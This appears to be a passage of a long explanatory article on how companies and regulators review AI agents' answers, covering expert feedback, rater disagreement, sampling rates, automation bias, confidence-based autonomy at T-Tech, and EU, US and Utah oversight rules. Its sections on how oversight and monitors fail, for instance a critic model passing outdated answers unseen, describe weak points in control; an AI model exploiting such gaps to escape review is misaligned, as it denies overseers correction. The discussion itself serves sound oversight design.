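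Drift also makes scores harder to interpret over time. Suppose the average review score falls from 4.1 in February to 3.7 in March. The agent may have got worse, a rule may have changed, or the reviewers may have become stricter. If the reviewers recorded why they marked answers down, the company can find out which happened. It can also mix some February answers into the March batch and ask reviewers to grade them under February's rules. If those answers score lower than they did in February, the reviewers have become stricter.

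### How a team can lose the experts' reasons

*Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes how HR experts at the software company SAP gave written feedback on an HR chatbot. They reviewed batches of 10 to 100 answers, and the developers fixed the main problems in the next version of the prompt. The paper doesn't report how much each revision helped. The experts' view was still useful, because it could differ from an automated judge's. One expert gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 3.32 out of 5 for usability, while the automated judge gave them 4.67.

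A project at an American university shows how such a route can close. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study, in the summer of 2025, of three developers building a chatbot to advise teachers, with help from the university's teaching consultants. Szymanski joined the team and observed its work for about 70 hours. The chatbot was still in development and outside regulated work, but people working at a bank would recognise the pressures.

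The developers first wanted to record real consultations but gave up the idea because recording could damage the trust between consultants and teachers. They then built a simulated teacher and paid 18 experts to answer its questions in writing. This produced more than 130 conversations, too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and trained on them without checking them directly first.

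The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to write criteria for an automated judge. The experts made the criteria more descriptive and found cases where they disagreed with the judge's scores. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see the effect of a change in wording, so most of their edits were minor. Some also found it hard to remember that their task was to improve the criteria, not the chatbot. One asked for live editing, so the group could change a description and immediately see the new score.

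At the next step, the team asked experts to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification for each. This proved too tedious, so the developers did some of the ratings themselves, because they thought they could now roughly predict what the experts would say, and used the automated judge for the rest. The team no longer received written reasons from experts, and could find a new problem only if a developer recognised it or an existing criterion covered it.

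The team also judged criteria by whether they separated one model from another. If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, the technical lead suspected that the criterion wasn't important. That makes sense when choosing between two models, but a company that has to follow changing rules would be wrong to treat such a criterion as unimportant, because it may cover the rule that changes next month.

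The experts' complaints explain some of the loss. One could do only two or three simulated conversations in one sitting because the questions were repetitive. Experts said that short typed answers didn't convey their deeper reasoning, and one suggested speaking instead. The same expert felt uneasy about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might do part of the job. Several trusted the project because their own university ran it and would have been less willing to help a commercial firm. Even if a company pays its reviewers to write notes, they may write less detailed ones if they think the notes will be used to replace them.

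### When experts disagree

The main objection to written feedback is that it consists of anecdotes from people who don't agree with each other. Some of the strongest evidence of this disagreement comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages, using the same instructions and a shared rubric of eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The results ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

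The psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong response could do the most damage. They also differed systematically, with average scores up to 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the overall average more stable but wouldn't establish who was right.

The psychiatrists gave different scores, and the researchers needed interviews to find out why. Each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. If a chatbot answers a despairing message by giving a hotline number and ending the conversation, a psychiatrist who puts safety first might give it 5, and one who values engagement might give it 1. The average of 3 matches neither opinion, and a company that uses it for training will be steering its model toward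 something no expert recommended.

Experts may agree more when the question is narrower. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among people who rated chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the rating criteria, but the raters weren't clinical experts, so they may have agreed partly because they had only the criteria to go on.

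In tax or lending, the law settles many disagreements that would stay unresolved in psychiatry. Two advisers who disagree about the size of a tax allowance, for example, can look it up. But until the regulator has given its view, they have nowhere to look up whether a screenshot counts as a "reasonable step". Disagreement between reviewers on such a question shows that the company needs somebody with the authority to choose an interpretation, which averaging their scores would hide.

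### From notes to counts and checks

Notes are also a poor guide to how common a problem is, because reviewers mostly read cases that software has flagged. But a company can use notes to decide what to count. For example, if a clinician writes that panic symptoms set off crisis warnings, the company can have clinicians review a random sample of 200 such warnings and judge whether each was needed. If they find 60 needless, the true share of needless warnings is probably between about 24% and 36%.

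A finding that recurs can also become an item in a rubric. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned users' feedback on a deployed AI scribe, which drafts doctors' notes, into a checklist that an automated judge can apply. They used data from more than 21,000 patient visits. In offline tests, the checklist covered more of the feedback than the alternatives and predicted human ratings better. The tests don't show whether the checklist improved the notes doctors received. Most of the researchers work at Abridge, a company in the field.

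This answers much of the objection, as long as experts stay involved in writing the rubric items. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarifies rubrics without human labels. Afterwards, the automated judges agreed more with each other but no more with people, which can happen when a clearer rubric still states the wrong standard.

Even a correct rubric item may not change the judge's verdict. In an experiment on medical conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric items, and the judge reversed its verdict in only 17% to 32% of cases. A small model had written the reversed items, so some may have been faulty. Still, the experiment resembles a rule change in which a regulator rejects screenshots that a lender used to accept. After changing an item to match a new rule, the company should test the judge on a few answers with known correct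 verdicts.

Notes about a changed rule should be checked the first time they appear. A monthly list of the most common complaints, like BMO's vote on edits, would leave out the tax adviser's note if nobody else had raised the same point. If every such note goes straight to the tax team, somebody can compare it with the official text that afternoon. The question about the sister will take longer to answer, but staff can handle cases with joint owners in the meantime.

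## How much should people review, and how many errors do they miss?

The tax adviser could write her note about the rent allowance only because she opened that answer and noticed that its figure was out of date. A company that reviews a small share of its agent's answers may not open a wrong one for days, and the reviewer who opens it may miss the error and approve it.

### How many answers to read

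If a share p of the agent's answers are wrong and people read n of them at random, the chance that they open at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example, 120 of the agent's 10,000 daily answers, or 1.2%, follow an outdated rule. A random sample of 100 answers will include at least one of those errors 70% of the time. If reviewers notice only 70% of the errors they read, the effective value of p drops to 0.012 × 0.70 = 0.0084, and the chance of catching at least one error drops to 57%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 355 reviews.

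Even then, one error in a hundred answers looks like an ordinary slip. The hundred answers will include two or more errors on the changed rule only about one day in three, so the company may need several days to see a pattern unless the reviewer names the rule in the note.

A company that knows which rule has changed can catch far more errors with the same number of reviews by checking only the answers that touch that rule. Of the 200 such answers a day, 60% are wrong, so 100 reviews would find about 60 errors, and even five would have a 99% chance of including at least one. The company can find these answers by searching its records for the old clause, which BMO's links between skills and clauses make possible. It should also search by topic, because an agent that ignored the rule altogether won't have recorded the clause.

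Targeted review works only for changes the company has noticed. If nobody there has read a court ruling, nobody will search for the answers it affects, and a random sample is one of the few ways to find them. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of the error rate across all the agent's work, which is why Grow Therapy reviews one alongside its flagged conversations. A team with time for 100 reviews could read 30 answers that involve the changed rule and 70 chosen at random. The 30 would contain about 18 errors, and reading more answers of that kind would mostly turn up the same ones.

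If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate all 300 answers would be correct 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For this agent, 1% is 100 wrong answers a day. If reviewers notice only 70% of errors, the rate could be as high as about 1.4%. Even perfect reviewers would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. The answers must also all come from after the latest rule change, because correct answers in February don't show whether the agent follows a rule that began in March.

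### Errors that reviewers read and approve

The 70% is an assumption, and some measured rates are much lower. In a study that Biro and colleagues published in April 2025, primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Others edited the draft but left the error in. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, though 75% of them still considered the drafts safe. The study was small, as between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, which implies about 20 participants.

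In a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and the habit of adopting automated advice unchecked to the way people divide their attention. If an agent is right 98.8% of the time, a reviewer sees about 82 correct answers for every wrong one and has little reason to read the next one closely. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have also found that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time.

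Experiments on AI advice usually include many more errors than one in 83, so they measure how readily people defer to a wrong answer and reveal little about boredom. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they wrongly believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

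The average result was more encouraging in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which tested a real language model. The study gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

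When the assistant was wrong, physicians who had the right answer were much more likely to keep it if they thought none of the assistant's sources supported its answer. This situation, with the physician right and the assistant wrong, arose in 48 of the 736 decisions. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so the questions where a wrong answer looked well supported may simply have been harder.

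An agent that follows a superseded rule can usually cite it accurately. If the agent in the rent example cites last year's guide, a reviewer who opens the guide will find the €1,000 allowance exactly as the agent stated it, which will make the error look correct. Checking citations is still normally a good habit. The dermatology assistant was right on 93% of questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the rest. But to help reviewers catch superseded rules, the review screen also needs to show when each source was in force, next to the date of the case.

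Explanations don't reliably keep reviewers from accepting AI errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

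Ease of checking may explain why some pathologists did much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a model that reads tissue images, which pathologists can examine for themselves. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and its error misled the pathologists in only 12 of those. Some of them would have been wrong on the other cases even without the model, so the result isn't directly comparable with the dermatology figures. Still, a tax reviewer who has the current rule on her screen is in a similar position to the pathologists, while having only the agent's own sources would put her closer to the dermatologists.

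These experiments on AI advice all involve medical work, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model support use written cases or structured tasks. Bank reviewers may do better if they have a checklist and enough time, or worse if they have already checked hundreds of payslips that week.

### False alarms and disagreements

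Reviewers also reject correct answers. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech in which a language model suggests each step and an employee accepts or corrects it. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable. In these cases the employee had, for example, softened the wording or made an optional check first.

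False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers, 12 of which are wrong. If they catch 70% of the errors and wrongly reject 2% of the correct answers, they will flag about 8 real errors and 20 correct answers, so only about three in ten flags will be right. If engineers changed the agent after every flag, most of their changes would be in response to answers that were already correct.

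Some rejections are a matter of taste, but experts can also read the same rule differently. At T-Tech, three evaluators independently score the same finished chat from 0 to 100 on a form that lists specific faults. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, is about 0.8, compared with 0.09 to 0.30 for the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses. The form probably accounts for much of the difference, since the psychiatrists had to judge open questions of care.

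Even 0.8 leaves room for large disagreements about a single case. Borovkov and colleagues assume that scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. If the 0.8 applies to one evaluator's score, two evaluators' scores for the same chat would typically differ by

30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 19 points

A scoring form can specify how many points to deduct for a wrong transfer, but reviewers still have to judge whether a banking-app screenshot is a "reasonable step" to verify income. If a lender's strict reviewer works on Mondays and a lenient one on Tuesdays, the agent will seem to make more errors on Mondays. The lender can give both reviewers the same 50 cases to see how much of the difference comes from them. Where they interpret a rule differently, the lender shouldn't count the case as an agent error until it has decided how to interpret the rule.

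### Can a reviewer make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, made a strong case in 2022 against relying on human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs each decision, even if that official almost never overrules the software.

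Working conditions make good oversight harder. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Green wants agencies to justify the algorithm itself, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt either.

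*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes the criticism seriously but asks when oversight does work, and judges it by whether it reduces risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements from this line of research, all of which an overseer has to meet. For the tax adviser, they would mean roughly this:

- causal power: she can stop or correct an answer
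- epistemic access: she can see what the agent relied on and which rule is in force
- self-control: she is alert enough to act on her own judgement
- fitting intentions: she is trying to find errors, not to empty the queue

A company can check each of these, which turns a general doubt into a test that a particular company may pass or fail. Even if the reply is right, much of Green's argument still holds, since a tired reviewer with no access to the current rule wouldn't count as an effective safeguard.

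Sampled review can also work without catching every error, because one catch can lead to a correction that covers every later case. Suppose reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors they read, as the doctors did. If they had to approve every answer in advance, two-thirds of the wrong answers would reach customers. If they instead reviewed 100 random answers a day, at the 1.2% error rate, they would have a 33% chance of catching at least one error in a day and a 94% chance in a week.

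That calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If none of the reviewers has heard of the new rule, they will all approve the old answer, and a year of review will catch no more of these errors than a day would. Reviewers therefore need to learn about a rule change before the first affected answers reach them. The defence also doesn't answer Green's point about legitimacy. A company could run a review loop that finds many errors and cite it to defend an agent that shouldn't be making those decisions at all.

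### Which remedies have evidence?

Companies can try to help their reviewers catch more errors, but the evidence for most of the usual methods is thin.

Planting known errors among the answers is the best supported method, at least for measuring how many errors reviewers miss. Dratsch and colleagues used it to measure deference to wrong suggestions. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so a company should pool results across a team. Some planted answers should follow a recently superseded rule, because a reviewer who is good at spotting arithmetic slips may still approve those. In sampled review, the planted answers never go to a customer. These studies didn't test whether people read more closely when they know about planted errors.

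A second reviewer would cut the share of missed errors from 30% to 9% (0.30²) if the two worked independently. To be independent, the second reviewer must not see the first one's verdict, as in T-Tech's blind scoring. But T-Tech measured how closely its evaluators agree, not how many more errors extra evaluators find, and people who learned from the same outdated guide will agree on the same wrong answer. Double review is probably most worthwhile in the first days after a rule change and where an error is hard to reverse.

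Limits on workload make sense if attention is the problem, and Green's remark about tight schedules is another reason for them. None of the studies here varied the workload, so they don't support any particular limit, such as 50 cases a day. A company could find its own limit by planting errors early and late in a shift and comparing how many of them reviewers catch at each time.

Protected practice means staff regularly work some cases without the agent, so they keep the skills they need to check it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from Santander's AI lab, proposes that banks preserve and govern people's competence to oversee agents. It offers a research agenda, with no evidence yet that the idea works in production. Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, but even very experienced ones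 lost almost half their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

If experts work the first 20 affected cases by hand after a rule changes, they get practice and the company gets reference answers under the new rule. Physicians in the dermatology study also recorded their own answer before they saw the assistant's. That may have helped them resist wrong advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first.

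### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20% to 25%. Halving the oversight would therefore save about 36% of variable costs, compared with about 11% for halving the token bill. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. The consultancy doesn't show the data behind these estimates.

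For an agent that gives 10,000 answers a day, reviewing 10% to 20% means 1,000 to 2,000 reviews. T-Tech's evaluators each score 100 chats a day, so this would take 10 to 20 full-time reviewers at their pace. Random review is also a slow way to find a changed rule. Reviewers who notice 70% of errors would read about 119 random answers to catch one error, which is more than a day's work for one person. They would read two or three if they reviewed only answers that touch the changed rule.

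Correcting the agent's work takes time as well. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock) reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. AI-drafted replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant medical details, and the study suggests they may create as much work as they save. But the researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what doctors would write and didn't time any editing.

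These costs give companies a reason to cut review. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks need evidence of where a human checkpoint catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. A low rate of intervention isn't enough evidence, because it could mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers approve everything. Companies can tell which by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

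### Letting a confidence score choose what people see

T-Tech reduced its review in stages. It first recorded how employees handled customers' requests and trained a model to predict their next action. The model then suggested actions, and employees approved or corrected the critical ones, such as sending a message or closing a chat. Those decisions became training data for a second model, called a critic, which estimates how likely an employee is to accept a proposed action. The software carries out a critical action without asking anybody only if

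critic's score ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. The company sets τ so that employees would accept a target share of the automated actions, for example 90%. At first, an employee still confirms the end of every session. Once the results are good enough, some sessions can run to the end without one.

In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, this system cut employees' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 seconds when staff worked alone to 139. It completed 45% of sessions without an employee. Another trial removed only the final confirmation, which cut active time from 188 to 150 seconds. Borovkov and colleagues call this a 25% reduction, but their figures give 20%. Quality scores didn't differ significantly in either trial.

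The critic's precision in an offline test was 74.7%. If the researchers calculated precision in the usual way, employees had rejected about a quarter of the actions the critic would have let through, though some of those rejections were probably matters of taste. A higher threshold would let fewer bad actions through but send more work to people.

Like an overall pass rate, T-Tech's quality scores might not reveal errors caused by a rule change. The company scores 400 random chats a day from each part of its traffic, enough to estimate the average score to within about 3 points. If a rule change made 1.2% of chats drop from 90 points to zero, the average would fall by only 1.1 points, which is within that margin of error.

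The critic becomes unreliable when a rule changes, because it was trained on answers employees accepted under the old rule. When the rent allowance falls from €1,000 to €600, an answer based on €1,000 still resembles those that employees approved last year, so it gets a high score and goes out without review. An employee who knew the new rule would reject it, but no employee sees it, so the critic's training data doesn't include a rejection.

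To guard against this kind of drift, T-Tech uses software that checks the screen every day for unfamiliar elements. For each topic, the company also tracks measures such as how often employees reject the end of a session or step in to correct it, and how satisfied customers are. If one of these measures crosses a limit, the topic goes back to human approval until the company has retrained both models and reset the threshold.

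These checks should catch a redesigned form, but they may miss a new tax allowance, because it changes nothing on the screen and a customer who is told she owes no tax will be satisfied. When no employee is present at the end of a session, nobody can reject the final step either. Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds depend on these signals staying reliable as the work changes, and that a decline in rarer cases can be hard to see in overall figures.

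A company can avoid much of this by returning a topic to human approval on the day a new rule takes effect, rather than waiting for a measure to get worse. It should also discard the old approvals on that topic before it retrains the critic. If it retrains a week after the change on the latest 14 days of decisions, half of them will reflect the old rule.

The company can reduce review again as evidence builds up, unless a regulator has set its own stages. If reviewers find no errors in 300 answers given since the rule change, the company can claim that no more than about 1% are wrong, provided that tests with planted errors have shown that the reviewers would notice mistakes. That may be enough for mistakes the company can easily reverse, but probably not for refusing a loan. With 200 affected answers a day, the company could collect its 300 reviews in two days. A topic that comes up five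 times a day would take two months, but reading all five takes so little time that the company may as well keep doing it. Some automated cases, chosen at random, should still go to reviewers without the critic's score attached.

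## What human review does the law require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that a person must approve everything an AI system does. Some laws require a person's approval for particular tasks, such as writing a therapy plan. The EU's AI Act will require that people can supervise and stop certain systems, but it doesn't specify how many outputs they must read. For much other work, including answers about a tax allowance, no AI law sets an amount of human review, although the company may still be liable for wrong advice.

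Regulators also publish a lot of guidance, which isn't law. A supervisor can ask a bank why it ignored guidance, but a fine normally has to be based on a binding rule.

### The EU's AI Act and its postponed dates

The Act's human-oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first consists of systems that companies use for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. Access to essential services includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. The second group consists of systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

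An agent that scores mortgage applicants would normally belong to the first group, but one that only sorts their payslips might not, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks as long as the system doesn't profile people.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For systems in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. A bank running a lending agent in late 2026 therefore has no duty under these provisions yet.

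Three articles matter most for a review loop:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the right competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months |
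| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a documented plan |

A bank that builds its own agent would be both provider and deployer. Under Article 26, a bank counts as meeting the duty to monitor if it follows the internal governance rules in financial-services law.

The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26 directly. Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it probably has little practical effect before the same dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the lawmakers also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Once Article 72 applies, much of what a provider's review loop already records, such as reviewers' findings and the results of rerun cases, could serve as evidence of monitoring.

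### Could sampled review satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It does not specify what share of outputs a person must read. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

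One paragraph of Article 14 does require prior approval. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The requirement covers only this kind of system, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean the rest of Article 14 to require a person's approval of every output. Reviewing a sample of outputs after they have been acted on could therefore be lawful for other high-risk systems.

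But sampling alone would often fall short. The overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a reviewer who reads 5% of last month's decisions hasn't seen the other 95%. Article 14 also aims to prevent or minimise harm. A lender can apologise a week later if its agent wrongly asks an applicant for a second payslip, but an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may have lost the house by then.

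A lender would have a better case under Article 14 if it combined sampling with live alerts, a way to stop the agent, and a person's approval of each refusal. No court has ruled on such an arrangement, since the duty hasn't taken effect.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already limits fully automated decisions about people. Its Article 22 allows a company to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects without human involvement only in certain circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented. In most of these cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender may therefore gain little from having an employee approve whatever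 the score implies.

### Banks and brokers

The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates bank supervision across the EU. In November 2025 it compared the AI Act with banking law, found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Its 2020 guidelines on lending already expect banks that use automated models to understand the models' limits, test their output regularly, and have procedures for overriding the models and escalating cases. Banks must make every effort to comply with these guidelines, though they are not binding law.

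The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is probably the binding rule that affects a review loop most directly. It requires banks to record, test, assess and approve changes to their software and other systems. It doesn't mention skills or prompts, but a bank would struggle to argue that a file which determines how an agent treats mortgage applications isn't part of its software.

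In November 2025, Singapore's monetary authority, MAS, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. MAS would expect firms to apply human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management in proportion to the risk. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but when MAS assesses a firm, it can consider how well the firm follows them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, warned in its December 2025 oversight report that AI agents may act without a person's validation and approval. FINRA created no new obligations in the report, but suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them.

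FINRA's existing rules are binding, and how much review they require depends on the audience as well as the technology. Under Rule 2210, a qualified supervisor has generally had to approve a written communication before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For messages to smaller audiences, the general duty to supervise allows a firm to review a selection chosen by risk. A firm may therefore be able to review only a sample of the answers an agent writes separately for each customer, but a supervisor would normally have to approve a text before the agent sends it to 500 customers.

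### Medical software and changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it after approval. That is awkward for AI software, which its maker may want to improve several times a year. In 2022 Congress therefore wrote into law the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes certain future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

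The FDA's guidance recommends three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, including the results the change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious areas on mammograms. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a new scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set. The company couldn't use that plan to start diagnosing bone disease, because the software must keep its intended use.

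A plan can describe a kind of change without specifying its content. For example, a company could propose to update drug-interaction warnings whenever a named medical authority revises them, and to release an update only if every category of past cases meets a fixed pass rate. This release condition resembles the admission rule in BMO's system. It is less certain whether the FDA would accept such a plan for a language-model agent, because editing one instruction can affect answers on unrelated subjects.

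Federal law exempts some software from FDA regulation if it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Human review therefore helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives its recommendations directly to patients.

The agency has also asked outside experts how to regulate generative AI devices, in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when they discussed mental health devices. Their advice isn't binding. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in an AI prescription scheme in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That was the clearest sign in 2026 of its approach to a deployed agent.

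### State limits on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Since August 2025, a company may offer therapy there through AI only if a licensed professional provides it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but needs the client's consent if the AI works from recorded or transcribed sessions. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with the client, and the professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

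Under that law, a company can't let an AI conduct therapy, no matter how many of the conversations humans review. Before relying on sampling, a company like Grow Therapy would have to establish that its AI coach isn't providing therapy as Illinois defines it.

Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025. Providers there may use AI for administrative support but must check its output for accuracy. Utah regulates mental-health chatbots mainly through disclosure, privacy and advertising rules. A company there can gain a legal defence if it keeps a written policy that covers, among other things, how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot.

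### Utah's staged review of prescriptions

Utah has also tested a gradual move from prior approval to sampled review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company during a trial that the office monitors. Under one agreement, the telehealth company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement originally covered 192 drugs, including statins and antidepressants. The AI can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a patient's treatment.

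A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

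- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each of the AI's decisions before the pharmacy receives the renewal.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement counts patients, not prescriptions in each class of medication, and requires review of every decision in the second phase. Press accounts differ from these terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase.

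To end the first phase, Doctronic must reach 250 patients and show consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a minimum rate.

Utah's later agreement with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set one, as the Utah Department of Commerce explains in its comparison of the two schemes. A third company, Nolla, began prescribing acne treatments through AI in October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

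| Company | Review before release | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | None reported |

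To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. Even with only four, the true disagreement rate could be about 4%, because 250 is a small sample. The 99% rule allows at most nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests, and with nine, the true rate could still be about 1.7%.

### What Doctronic's first results show

Over the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

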